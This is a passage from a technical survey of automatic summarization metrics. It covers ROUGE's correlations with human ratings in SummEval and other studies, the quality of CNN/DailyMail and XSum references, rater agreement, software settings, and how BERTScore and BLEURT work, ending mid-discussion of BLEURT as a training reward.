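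In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had three experts read each article and rate its summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence (how well the sentences form a whole), consistency (factual agreement with the article), fluency (the quality of individual sentences), and relevance (the choice of important content). The researchers also scored the summaries against 11 references per article, far more than usual. The paper describes 16 models, but its ratings table lists 17 systems, and *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) also counts 17 in the data. The table gives system-level correlations as Kendall's τ.

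| Score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| BERTScore (F₁) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| chrF (shared character sequences) | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Length of passages copied from the article | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

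With 17 systems, τ has to reach about 0.37 to differ significantly from zero. None of the ROUGE scores in the table reaches that threshold for coherence, and ROUGE-L falls short of it for all four qualities. ROUGE-1's τ of 0.41 for relevance means it orders about 71% of system pairs the same way the experts do.

The high correlations with consistency seem surprising after the wrong dates and invented causes in the last section, but copying may explain them. The metric in the bottom row measures only the length of the passages a summary copies, without using a reference, and it correlates with consistency better than ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2 does. The four extractive systems all averaged at least 4.97 out of 5 for consistency, because copied sentences are seldom false, while the averages of the abstractive systems went as low as 3.27. Fabbri and colleagues also suspect that metrics which match longer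 word sequences benefit from how much the models copy. ROUGE-3 may be detecting copying more than errors, in which case the correlation would be weaker among systems that all write their own sentences.

The averages also hide large errors for individual systems. Improve-abs, an abstractive model from 2018, scores 39.9 on ROUGE-1, the same as the baseline that copies an article's first three sentences. The experts gave the baseline 4.16 for coherence, 4.98 for consistency and 4.14 for relevance, but gave Improve-abs only 2.28, 3.27 and 3.15.

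ROUGE-2 did much better in the first project than in *SummEval* because the raters were judging different things. Raters in the first project judged how much of the reference a summary conveyed, which ROUGE-2 measures more crudely using the same reference. Their task gave them no reason to penalize an invented fact or a clumsy sentence. The *SummEval* experts judged how well each summary served as a summary of the article. When the reference is poor, as references in CNN/DailyMail often are, the two kinds of rating will differ.

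The coefficients also have to be converted before they can be compared, since Kendall's τ is usually smaller than Pearson's *r* for the same data. If both scores are normally distributed, *r* = sin(πτ/2), so a τ of 0.41 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.60 and a τ of 0.29 to about 0.45. Some of the apparent decline from the DUC years to *SummEval* comes from the switch from *r* to τ.

### Telling good summaries apart

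As summarization systems improve, metrics need to work on high-quality summaries. In *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, Peyrard (2019) noted that the rated summaries from TAC 2008 and 2009 were mostly mediocre by later standards, so nobody knew whether the metrics still worked on better ones.

Peyrard had no human ratings of better summaries either, and tested whether the metrics agreed with one another. A search program assembled about 160,000 summaries for the TAC topics, optimizing one of five metrics at a time. Peyrard kept those that beat a standard extractive baseline on at least one metric, about 102 per topic. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L had agreed fairly well on the original human-rated summaries (τ = 0.53), but did not agree on the high-scoring set (τ = −0.19). Even for ROUGE-2 and JS-2, which both work on word pairs, τ fell from 0.89 to 0.28.

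Two metrics that rank the same summaries in opposite orders can't both match human judgment. But the experiment can't show which one is wrong, and ROUGE-2 might have matched human judgment throughout.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the analysis and found that metrics disagree in any narrow band of scores, including low ones. They suggest that summaries with similar scores are similar in quality and therefore hard to rank. Peyrard had anticipated part of this objection, pointing out that the high-scoring set spans 38% of the full range of scores and the human-rated set 35%. Another problem is that Peyrard admitted a summary to the high-scoring set if it did well on any one metric, so a summary whose ROUGE-L score the search had raised could get in with poor scores on every other metric. This kind of selection produces negative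 correlations by itself. The experiment is good evidence that raising one metric needn't raise the others, but weaker evidence that metrics behave differently on good summaries.

Human ratings of strong systems give more direct but mixed evidence. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* recomputed the correlations for progressively smaller groups of top systems. Among abstractive systems, ROUGE-2 stayed highly correlated with human ratings at every group size. Among extractive systems, the ROUGE correlations improved as the group shrank. When the group mixed both kinds, all the metrics did worse, and some correlations turned negative for the smallest groups. On the older TAC 2009 data, ROUGE-2's correlation was negative for any group smaller than the top 50. These correlations rest on very few data points, and the researchers did not test them for significance.

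Mixing different kinds of systems in one comparison became a bigger problem when large language models arrived. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared models trained on summarization datasets with OpenAI's GPT-3, which received only a description of the task. In about 1,000 preference judgments, people overwhelmingly preferred GPT-3's summaries, but ROUGE ranked them low. The paper concluded that neither reference-based nor reference-free metrics could evaluate these summaries reliably. ROUGE probably ranked them low because a model trained on CNN/DailyMail learns to imitate the length, phrasing and choice of detail of the highlights used as references. GPT-3 had not been trained to do that, so its summaries have fewer matches with the reference on every article.

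### Why the coefficients differ

A small model accounts for much of this. Suppose a metric's score for system *i* on document *j* is

$$x_{ij}=q_i+b_i+e_{ij}$$

where *q* is the system's quality according to people, *b* is a bias that follows the system everywhere (a habit of copying, say, or of writing at length), and *e* is an error peculiar to one summary. Let *q* have variance 1 across systems, *b* variance *B* and *e* variance *E*, all independent. After averaging over *M* documents, the correlation between score and quality is

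$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+B+E/M}}$$

With *E* = 10 and no bias (*B* = 0), *r* is 0.30 for a single document and 0.95 for the average over 100. The same metric could therefore look nearly useless in one paper and nearly perfect in another. If *B* is 0.5, the correlations are 0.29 and 0.79, and averaging over more documents cannot raise the correlation above 0.82.

This is the usual explanation for why metrics do better on systems than on single texts. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) is often cited as an example of low agreement with human ratings. It tested 21 metrics on the output of three text-generation systems, none of them summarizers, and found that the metrics reflected human judgments only weakly and that how well they did so depended on the dataset and the system.

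For extractive systems on CNN/DailyMail, however, *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* found that most metrics followed human ratings more closely when comparing summaries of the same article than when comparing systems. MoverScore's correlation was 0.74 within documents and 0.05 across systems. This can happen when the systems are about equally good on average but do well on different articles. On a given article, the metric can give a higher score to the system that picked the right sentences. Averaged over 100 articles, the systems barely differ in quality, so the metric's biases determine the ranking.

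The range of quality also affects the correlation. Suppose dropping the weak systems cuts the standard deviation of *q* to a third while the errors stay the same size. With *B* = 0.5 and 100 documents, the correlation falls from 0.79 to 0.40, though the metric is no worse. In the 2007 DUC data, Conroy and Dang found a correlation between ROUGE-2 and responsiveness of 0.88 among the systems and 0.91 with the ten human writers added. Among the human writers alone, who were all rated near the top of the scale, it was 0.41 and not significant.

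Mixing different kinds of system increases *B*. Extractive systems probably share most of their biases, so the biases largely cancel when comparing these systems with each other, but not when comparing them with abstractive systems or GPT-3.

Using more references mainly reduces *E*, because a good paraphrase has more chances to match. In Lin's 2003 multi-article data, which had 30 judged summaries per system, using four references instead of one raised ROUGE-2's correlation from 0.69 to 0.79. On the ten-word summaries, which had 624 per system, four references were no better than one, presumably because averaging over so many summaries had already removed most of that error.

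In *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, Deutsch and Roth (2020) examined which words ROUGE and BERTScore match between a summary and its reference. They argue that the scores mostly reflect whether the two texts discuss the same topics, not how much information they share. This would fit ROUGE's history, since topic overlap separates good summaries from bad quite well when some systems miss a story's main subject. It is less useful once every system finds the subject and the remaining differences are in what they say about it.

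### Does ROUGE correlate poorly with human judgment?

How closely ROUGE follows human ratings depends on the quality being rated and the systems being compared. It has repeatedly reached correlations of 0.8 and above when ranking a wide range of systems by how much reference content they cover. It correlates poorly with ratings of coherence, even at the system level and with 11 references. It also correlates poorly with human ratings when the systems are strong and of different kinds, a comparison that researchers often want to make in new papers.

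For individual summaries, ROUGE is better than chance but far from reliable. On the TAC data, Peyrard reports a within-topic τ of 0.39 between ROUGE-2 and responsiveness, which means that ROUGE-2 picks the better of two summaries about 70% of the time if there are no ties. Böhm and colleagues found lower correlations on news summaries, around 0.3. Training needs a score that works on individual summaries, and the well-known DUC correlations are little evidence that ROUGE does.

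The practical value of such a correlation depends on how much it lowers the cost of human evaluation. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussman and Liang, 2018) studies how far an automatic metric can reduce that cost without biasing the result. In the basic method, people rate a sample of a system's summaries, and the evaluator runs the metric on all of the summaries. If the sample's average metric score is higher than the full set's, the sample was probably easier than average, so the evaluator lowers the average human rating. Even a large bias in the metric doesn't harm the estimate, because it affects the sample and the full set equally.

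If the metric's correlation with quality across the system's summaries is *r*, the best adjustment of this kind cuts the variance of the estimate, and therefore the number of ratings needed, by a fraction *r*². At *r* = 0.3 the reduction is 9%. Halving the number of ratings would take a correlation of 0.71. Disagreement among raters makes the reduction smaller, because the metric can't predict how individual raters will differ. If the variance from disagreement equals the variance in quality, the 9% becomes 4.5%, and an evaluator who would have needed 1,000 ratings still needs 955.

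## How reliable the reference summaries, the raters and the software are

Even if counting overlap is a sound idea, any of three problems can lower the correlation between ROUGE and human ratings. The reference summaries may be poor, the raters may disagree or respond to the wrong things, and the program that computes ROUGE may contain errors.

### The CNN/DailyMail highlights

When Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles from 1 to 7, the reference summaries averaged 5.54, while the first three sentences of each article averaged 6.23. A system that imitated the references perfectly would therefore have received lower ratings than one that copied those three sentences.

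Length explains part of the gap, since the copied summaries averaged 475 characters and the highlights 314. Among the copied summaries, each extra 100 characters was associated with 0.34 more points of quality. At that rate, copied summaries of 314 characters would score about 5.68, still slightly above the highlights. That adjustment may be too large, because among the highlights each extra 100 characters was associated with only 0.14 more points. Using this lower rate, the shortened copied summaries would score 6.00.

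The researchers checked a sample of the ratings themselves to see whether the labelers had made a mistake. In 20 of 143 cases, labelers had scored the copied sentences at least 3 points higher than the highlights, and in 7 they had scored the highlights at least 3 points higher. In the group of 20, 13 highlights left out a key point of the article and 10 stated something the article did not contain, so at least three did both. News sites often write highlights for readers who have already seen the headline, but the dataset leaves the headlines out. Excluding these 20 cases would close about 0.5 points of the 0.69-point gap between the copied sentences and the highlights.

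One of the study's sample articles shows how a poor reference summary affects ROUGE. The Daily Mail reported that a Dutch company had hired pole-dancing robots to attract people to an event in London. The highlights, which serve as the reference, mention neither the company nor the event, only that the robots are built from old car parts and that an artist named Giles Walker first made them for a show. The highlights scored 3 out of 7. A model trained on CNN/DailyMail highlights also wrote about the car parts and Walker's show, and its summary scored 4. The first three sentences of the article, which do report the hire, scored 7. ROUGE-1, calculated by hand without stemming, is 0.63 for the model's summary and 0.15 for the copied sentences. A careful person comparing both with the highlights would also have rated the model's summary higher, so the fault here lies with the reference.

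### Better references, and more of them

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) measured how much reference quality affects the correlations. Crowd workers rated both the reference summaries and the summaries from up to 18 model setups on CNN/DailyMail and on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence references. Faithfulness is the share of summaries judged true to the article, and the other two ratings run from 1 to 5. Pegasus is a model trained on each dataset's references. The last three columns give system-level correlations as Kendall's τ.

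| Dataset and quality | References | Pegasus | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, faithfulness | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| CNN/DailyMail, coherence | 3.20 | 3.93 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| CNN/DailyMail, relevance | 3.94 | 4.38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| XSum, faithfulness | 0.37 | 0.57 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| XSum, coherence | 4.13 | 4.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
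| XSum, relevance | 3.00 | 3.85 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Raters judged only 37% of the XSum references faithful. XSum takes the opening sentence of each BBC article as the reference and removes it from the article, so the system never sees details that appear only in that sentence. It can match them only by guessing. This may be why ROUGE-L has no positive correlation with faithfulness on XSum. The measured correlation of −0.27 is too close to zero, given the number of systems, to show that the true correlation is negative.

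ROUGE-L correlates best with the ratings for the two qualities on which the references scored about 4 out of 5, and less well where they scored about 3. BERTScore, which compares word meanings instead of matching exact words, has almost the same correlations as ROUGE-L in every row. If exact word matching were the main problem, BERTScore should have done better. BLEURT does somewhat better on CNN/DailyMail, so the method of comparison matters a little. But no method gets a positive correlation with faithfulness from the XSum references.

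Zhang and colleagues then paid six freelance writers to summarize 50 articles from each dataset in about 50 words, with three writers per article. Crowd workers judged 93% of a sample of the new summaries faithful, compared with 64% of the original references over both datasets. When the researchers recomputed ROUGE-L on XSum with the same formula but used the freelance summaries as references, its correlation with faithfulness changed from negative to clearly positive. They plot this result without giving a coefficient, and they tested only one metric and one quality. The freelancers also had the full article, including the opening sentence that XSum removes.

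Freelancers needed 12 to 15 minutes to summarize each article, so some researchers now let language models write the references. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) does this because large models' summaries averaged 4.5 out of 5 in Zhang and colleagues' ratings, while the original references averaged 3.6. *References Matter* warns that this may introduce new biases, because summaries of the same article vary much less between models than between people.

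Even good references add noise, and some metrics are more sensitive than others to the choice of reference. When *References Matter* ranked the 16 older SummEval systems by ROUGE-1 with one randomly chosen reference per article, the average τ between two such rankings was 0.48, so about a quarter of the system pairs changed order. The average τ was 0.39 for BLEU, 0.68 for BERTScore and 0.79 for BLEURT. When ROUGE used the best match among several references, it needed five to ten of them to be about as stable as BERTScore with one.

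The CNN/DailyMail highlights are also unusual as human summaries. SummEval has ten extra references per article, written by crowd workers. The original highlights got lower n-gram scores against those ten references than nearly every system did.

But better references don't always help. In the same study, three linguistics students rated four language models' summaries of 48 documents, each with five carefully written human references. The metrics correlated weakly or not at all with the ratings of individual summaries, and adding references made no difference. The models' average ratings were all between 4.1 and 4.8 out of 5, so there was little difference in quality to detect.

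### What raters respond to

Changing the raters can change the result as much as changing the references. SummEval had experts and crowd workers rate the same summaries, and *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) cites it as a case where the two groups' ratings had almost no correlation. A metric therefore can't agree closely with both groups. The SummEval correlations given earlier use the experts' ratings, and a researcher who could afford only crowd workers might have drawn quite different conclusions about ROUGE.

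Raters can also agree with each other and still judge something other than what the researchers intended. Ziegler and colleagues had this problem at OpenAI in 2019, in an earlier attempt to train summarizers on human choices. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the labelers preferred summaries that copied from the source, and the resulting model wrote summaries that the labelers rated highly but the researchers considered fairly poor.

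For the 2020 study, the team therefore trained its labelers much more closely. New labelers practised on examples the researchers had already judged. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, regularly judged some of the same pairs themselves, and dismissed the labelers who performed worst.

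On pairs of summaries from one supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Across the training data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Researchers' agreement with each other ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and rose to about 95% when they discussed the pair. So much of the disagreement probably came from one reader noticing things that another missed.

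The 77% shows that the labelers had learned the researchers' standard, which the project needed, but not that other readers would share it.

Liu and colleagues tested how much raters' judgments depend on the article at all. They took summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles by 12 systems and had workers from the same pool score them in different ways:

- without seeing the article, by how much they liked the summary
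- against the article, by how well the summary covered the important information
- against the reference, by how similar the content was
- by checking which of the reference's individual facts the summary contained, with a penalty for summaries longer than the reference

At the system level, scores given against the article had a correlation of 0.93 with scores given without it, but −0.25 with scores given against the reference. With 12 systems, the second correlation is not significantly different from zero. The table shows how each kind of score correlates with ROUGE-1 (Kendall's τ) and summary length (Pearson's *r*).

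| | Without the article | Against the article | Against the reference | Fact checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | −0.06 | −0.21 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Length | 0.83 | 0.88 | −0.55 | −0.30 |

ROUGE-1 is either excellent or useless here, depending on which question the raters answered. The two 2020 projects in the last section differed in the same way, but here the summaries and the pool of workers stayed the same.

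Some preference for length is reasonable when the task is to judge coverage. But raters who hadn't seen the article preferred longer summaries almost as strongly, even though they couldn't know what a summary left out or got wrong. Either the raters who had the article paid little attention to it, or the 12 systems differed so little in coverage that style decided the scores. Liu and colleagues also looked at four workers who had each rated about 20 articles. On average, the scores a worker gave with the article had a correlation of 0.40 with the same worker's scores without it, but only 0.19 with other workers' scores with the article. The sample is small, but it suggests that personal taste influenced the scores.

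In a further comparison of four models, GPT-3 also scored highest when raters judged the summaries with or without the article, and lowest when they judged them against the reference. When the references were not the standard, raters scored them below all four models. Liu and colleagues warn that models tuned on human feedback may do well in such evaluations because they fit raters' general tastes. A reward model trained on ratings like these would learn those tastes too.

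Raters agree more when the questions are more specific. Liu and colleagues report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha was 0.76 for checking individual facts, 0.22 for scoring summaries against the article, and 0.49 for SummEval's crowd workers. Agreement also falls when the summaries are about equally good. Zhang and colleagues had six people compare freelancers' summaries with those of an instruction-tuned GPT-3. Overall, raters preferred the two about equally, and alpha for the general preference was 0.07, though individual raters had stable preferences for one or the other. One rater had also written summaries for the study, mostly in original wording, but preferred the model's summaries, which copied much more, 57% of the time.

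Many studies also collect too few ratings to separate similar systems. Liu and colleagues estimate that when two systems differ by one or two points of ROUGE-1 recall, fact checking on 100 articles would detect the difference only about 20% of the time, and 500 articles would raise that to about 50%. ROUGE-1 recall over all 500 articles ranked 59 of the 66 possible pairs of the 12 systems in the same order as the fact checkers did. The seven pairs it got wrong were all among the 22 with the closest human scores, where some of the human rankings may be wrong too.

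### Software and settings

According to *References Matter*, 79% of summarization papers at three leading language-processing conferences in 2023 and 2024 used ROUGE. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications that report ROUGE and found that most omit settings needed to reproduce the scores. Many also used packages with bugs that produce incorrect scores. Since few papers name their package, readers usually cannot tell which published scores are wrong.

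Even programs without errors can give the same summary different scores. In the robot example, stemming raises the score of the copied sentences from 0.15 to 0.18, because "shows" (trade shows) then matches the "show" for which Walker built the robots. The model's summary scores 0.63 if the program treats "£2,500" as one word, and 0.62 if it splits the number at the comma.

ROUGE-L has a larger ambiguity because Lin defined one version for single sentences and another for whole summaries. The whole-summary version compares each reference sentence with all the candidate's sentences and combines the matches. Suppose the reference is "The company cut 200 jobs. Shares fell sharply in May." and the candidate has the same two sentences in reverse order. The whole-summary version gives 1.0. A program that ignores the sentence break and finds the longest common subsequence of the two full texts gives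 0.5, because it can match only one of the two sentences.

Small differences between ROUGE packages matter when researchers copy a competitor's score from an earlier publication instead of recomputing it. Nine of Liu and colleagues' 12 systems are within 1.7 ROUGE-1 points of each other, so a one-point discrepancy between packages could reorder many of them.

Software errors probably explain little of the weak correlation with human ratings. A correlation study normally scores all systems with the same program, and an error that adds the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. To change the correlation, an error would have to affect some kinds of system more than others, such as those that write many short sentences. The choice of settings can matter more, as the wide spread among Graham's ROUGE versions showed.

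### The highest score a metric could reach

Disagreement among raters limits how well any metric can do. Suppose that each pair of summaries has one choice that most people would make, and that each rater makes it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two raters then agree with probability

$$a=p^2+(1-p)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

In OpenAI's training data, two raters agree 72% of the time. If all pairs of summaries are equally hard, a perfect metric, one that always picks the majority's choice, would agree with a single rater 83% of the time. If raters are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the limit is 72%. For any mixture in between, the limit lies between these two values.

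The table applies this to the agreement rates that Stiennon and colleagues measured on pairs of summaries from the same model.

| Source of both summaries | Two labelers agree | Limit for a perfect metric |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model | 69% | 69–80% |
| Reddit, 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model | 71% | 71–82% |
| Reddit, 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback | 60% | 60–73% |
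| CNN/DailyMail, 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model | 67% | 67–79% |

The true limits are probably near the upper ends. For the smallest model, the equal-difficulty assumption predicts that the majority vote of three labelers would agree with a fourth 74% of the time. The study found the same rate, using groups of three or more. If the labelers had been either unanimous or evenly split on each comparison, the vote would have agreed with another labeler only 69% of the time, the same as a single labeler.

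An agreement rate of 70% is therefore much better than it looks, and a metric that agreed with single labelers 90% of the time on such pairs would be suspicious. But rater noise explains only a small part of ROUGE's disagreement with labelers. ROUGE agreed with single labelers on 58% of the smallest model's pairs, which corresponds to about 63% agreement with the majority's choice under the equal-difficulty assumption.

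Rater noise matters even less at the system level, because averaging over 100 articles removes most of it. But a preference that the raters share, such as one for longer summaries, remains after averaging, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that it can completely change the ranking of systems.

Noise from the references can be treated similarly. If two rankings from independently chosen references correlate at ρ, neither can correlate above √ρ with anything else, including a perfect human ranking. For ROUGE-1 with one reference, the τ of 0.48 from *References Matter* corresponds to a ρ of about 0.68 and a maximum Pearson correlation of 0.83, or a τ of about 0.62. Averaging over 11 references would raise that maximum to a τ of about 0.87. These figures are rough because they assume normally distributed scores and count only the noise from the choice of reference.

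On XSum, poor references could account for nearly all of ROUGE's failure to track faithfulness, but they can't explain as much of the SummEval results. Even with SummEval's 11 references per article and expert ratings, ROUGE-1's correlations with relevance and coherence were less than half the estimated maximum of 0.87. Most of that shortfall must have other causes, including the qualities that a count of shared words doesn't measure.

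## Metrics trained to predict human ratings, from BLEURT to language-model judges

In the news ratings that Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues collected, BERTScore agreed with people's judgments no better than ROUGE-L did, while BLEURT did somewhat better on CNN/DailyMail. BERTScore and BLEURT both use a neural network instead of counting words, but only BLEURT was trained on human ratings. Comparing the two gives a first idea of how much the ratings contribute.

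### BERTScore: matching words by meaning

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) argues for comparing what words mean instead of how they are spelled. In its example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". The first shares the neighbouring words "people like" with the reference, while the second shares only "cars".

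Because BERT's vectors depend on context, "bank" gets one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan". The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. BERTScore pairs each reference word with the most similar candidate word and averages the similarities, which gives a recall. Starting from the candidate's words gives a precision:

$$R=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\,s_{ij}\qquad P=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{i}\,s_{ij}$$

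Here the reference has *m* words, the candidate has *k*, and *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between the reference's *i*-th word and the candidate's *j*-th. F₁ combines the two as it does for ROUGE. Suppose the reference is "company cut jobs", the candidate is "firm slashed jobs", and the similarities are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | firm | slashed | jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **company** | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
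| **cut** | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| **jobs** | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The highest values in the rows are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.95, so recall is 0.87, and precision is the same. ROUGE-1 would be 0.33.

Every word gets some credit under this scheme. If the candidate also contained "yesterday", whose best match might have a similarity of 0.35, precision would only fall to 0.74. Even unrelated sentences score well above 0. To make the scores easier to read, Zhang and colleagues average the scores of a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline *b* and report (score − *b*)/(1 − *b*), which leaves all rankings unchanged. BERTScore may also penalize a wrong number less than ROUGE does, because "200" and "900" occur in much the same contexts and their vectors are probably close.

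The researchers tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, but no summarizers. There was little room to improve the ranking of whole translation systems. Across 16 German–English systems, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was already 0.971, and BERTScore's was 0.999. Across five Turkish–English systems, BERTScore's correlation was lower than BLEU's (0.50 against 0.66), but five systems are too few to show much. The researchers used human ratings from an older translation dataset to choose which of BERT's layers should supply the vectors, but they did not train the network on ratings.

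### How Google trained BLEURT

BERTScore compares two texts by a fixed rule, whereas *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) trains a network to make the comparison. BERT takes the reference and the candidate together as input and produces one vector *v* for the pair. An added layer turns *v* into a predicted rating, *ŷ* = *Wv* + *b*. Training adjusts both BERT and this layer to reduce the squared difference between *ŷ* and the rating people gave.

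BERT can learn this from a few thousand ratings, but the result may not generalize. Text generators also improve every year, so a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may not be able to tell the best systems of 2019 apart. Sellam and colleagues therefore added a stage between BERT's general training and the human ratings. They took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered copies, in three ways:

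- They blanked out up to 15 words of a passage and had BERT fill the gaps, which usually gives a fluent text with a different meaning.
- They had translation models turn a passage into another language and back into English, which gives paraphrases along with some realistic mistakes.
- They deleted random words from about 30% of the copies, to prepare the metric for truncated or empty output.

Nobody rated these pairs. The network instead learned to predict nine signals that a computer can calculate for each pair. Three are the BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values. One gives the probabilities that the original passage implies the altered one, contradicts it or does neither, according to a separate classifier. Another tells whether the copy came from back-translation or gap-filling. The last four estimate how likely one text is to be a back-translation of the other, through French or German and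 in both directions. For an original *z* and a copy *z̃*, the French version is

$$\frac{\log P(\tilde z\mid z)}{|\tilde z|},\qquad P(\tilde z\mid z)\approx P_{\text{fr}\to\text{en}}(\tilde z\mid z_{\text{fr}})$$

where *z*_fr is the most probable French translation of *z*. The exact probability would be a sum over all possible French sentences, which is too long to compute. Dividing by the length of the copy keeps long texts from scoring low merely for being long.

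The signals correct one another's errors. If BERT filled the gap in "the company ___ 200 jobs in May" with "created", ROUGE-1 would still be 0.86, but the classifier should label the pair a contradiction.

In the final stage, Sellam and colleagues trained the network on human ratings of translations from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which also runs a contest for metrics.

### How much the ratings added

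The table gives correlations (Kendall's τ) with human ratings of single sentences translated into English, averaged over seven language pairs for each year. Training for each year's test used only ratings from earlier years. RoBERTa is a stronger successor to BERT.

| Metric | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, sentence version | 0.324 | 0.228 | 0.227 |
| BERTScore with BERT | 0.533 | 0.310 | 0.300 |
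| BERTScore with RoBERTa | 0.580 | 0.329 | 0.320 |
| BLEURT without the synthetic stage | 0.598 | 0.345 | 0.332 |
| BLEURT | 0.625 | 0.356 | 0.338 |

BLEURT comes first every year. The drop after 2017 is due more to noisier test ratings than to worse metrics. In each of the three years, BERTScore with the same BERT network achieves about two thirds of BLEURT's gain over BLEU without training on human ratings. Training on ratings adds most of the rest, and the synthetic stage adds a little more.

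BLEURT's lead also shrinks on the comparison most relevant to a reward, which is between translations of the same sentence. The official WMT measure in 2018 and 2019 counted only pairs of such translations whose ratings clearly differed. On this measure, BLEURT averaged 0.381 in 2018, against 0.371 for BERTScore with RoBERTa, and both averaged 0.336 in 2019.

The synthetic stage matters more when the training ratings are unrepresentative. Sellam and colleagues tested this by training on the worse translations from 2017 and testing on the better ones, using a skew factor to control how far apart the two groups were. All the metrics did worse as the test translations improved. Without the synthetic stage, BLEURT fell below BERTScore at a training skew of 1.0 and below BLEU at 1.5. With it, BLEURT stayed ahead until the most extreme skew, 3.0. That setting left only 11.9% of the 5,344 training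 ratings, nearly all for bad translations.

A second test used WebNLG, a contest in which programs describe database facts about buildings, cities or artists in ordinary sentences. People had rated 4,677 reference–candidate pairs from nine systems for semantics, grammar and fluency. BERT trained directly on these ratings needed about a third of them to beat older metrics on most of the tasks. With the synthetic stage first, 836 ratings were enough to make it competitive. The full BLEURT's training on translation ratings carried over to WebNLG, but without any WebNLG ratings it was only about as good as BERTScore, which is not trained on ratings.

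When the researchers removed the synthetic signals one at a time, they found that learning to predict BERTScore, implication and back-translation improved BLEURT, while learning to predict BLEU and ROUGE made it slightly worse. They kept BLEU and ROUGE anyway, in case these signals helped with other tasks. *MISMATCH* (Murugesan, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2023) got a better result from overlap scores. Its network receives existing metric scores as inputs alongside the two texts, which improved its predictions a good deal. Scores that take little compute, such as ROUGE, helped about as much as neural scores that take far more. A network can learn when an input score is reliable, but if the score is a training target, the network has to reproduce its errors too.

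Few ratings of summaries were available. Murugesan and colleagues trained on seven tasks, with 240,287 rated translations but only 1,600 rated summaries, all from SummEval. Their average τ on held-out summaries was 0.30.

### From translations to summaries

Sellam and colleagues built BLEURT to compare sentences and tested it on translations and WebNLG descriptions, not on summaries. Later researchers applied it to summaries without retraining it. In Zmandar and colleagues' word-replacement test, BLEURT did little better than chance, although its synthetic training data included millions of texts that BERT had altered in much the same way. The poor result may be partly because the test used passages from annual reports, which are much longer than the sentences BLEURT was meant for.

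More generally, such metrics probably work less well on summaries than on translations, because two good summaries of an article can report different facts. A good translation and a good reference both express everything in the source sentence, so they should mean the same thing, and a metric that compares meanings well will measure quality well. When a summary leaves out a fact that the reference writer happened to include, a better comparison of meaning doesn't show whether that fact mattered, because neither BERTScore nor BLEURT takes the article as input.

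### BLEURT as a training reward

Less than a year after BLEURT was published at a conference, Shu and colleagues at the South Korean company NAVER tried it as a reward for translation models. They wanted to know whether training on it would improve translations or produce meaningless text that scored well. BLEU and BLEURT both compare the output with a reference, so training one model on each changes the method of comparison but not the dependence on a reference.

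For each source sentence, the translation model proposes ten candidates. Call the one with the highest reward *Y*⁺ and the one with the lowest *Y*⁻. With *R* for the reward and *s* for the translation model's own score, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(0,\;m-s(Y^{+})+s(Y^{-})\big),\qquad m=\alpha\big(R(Y^{+})-R(Y^{-})\big)$$

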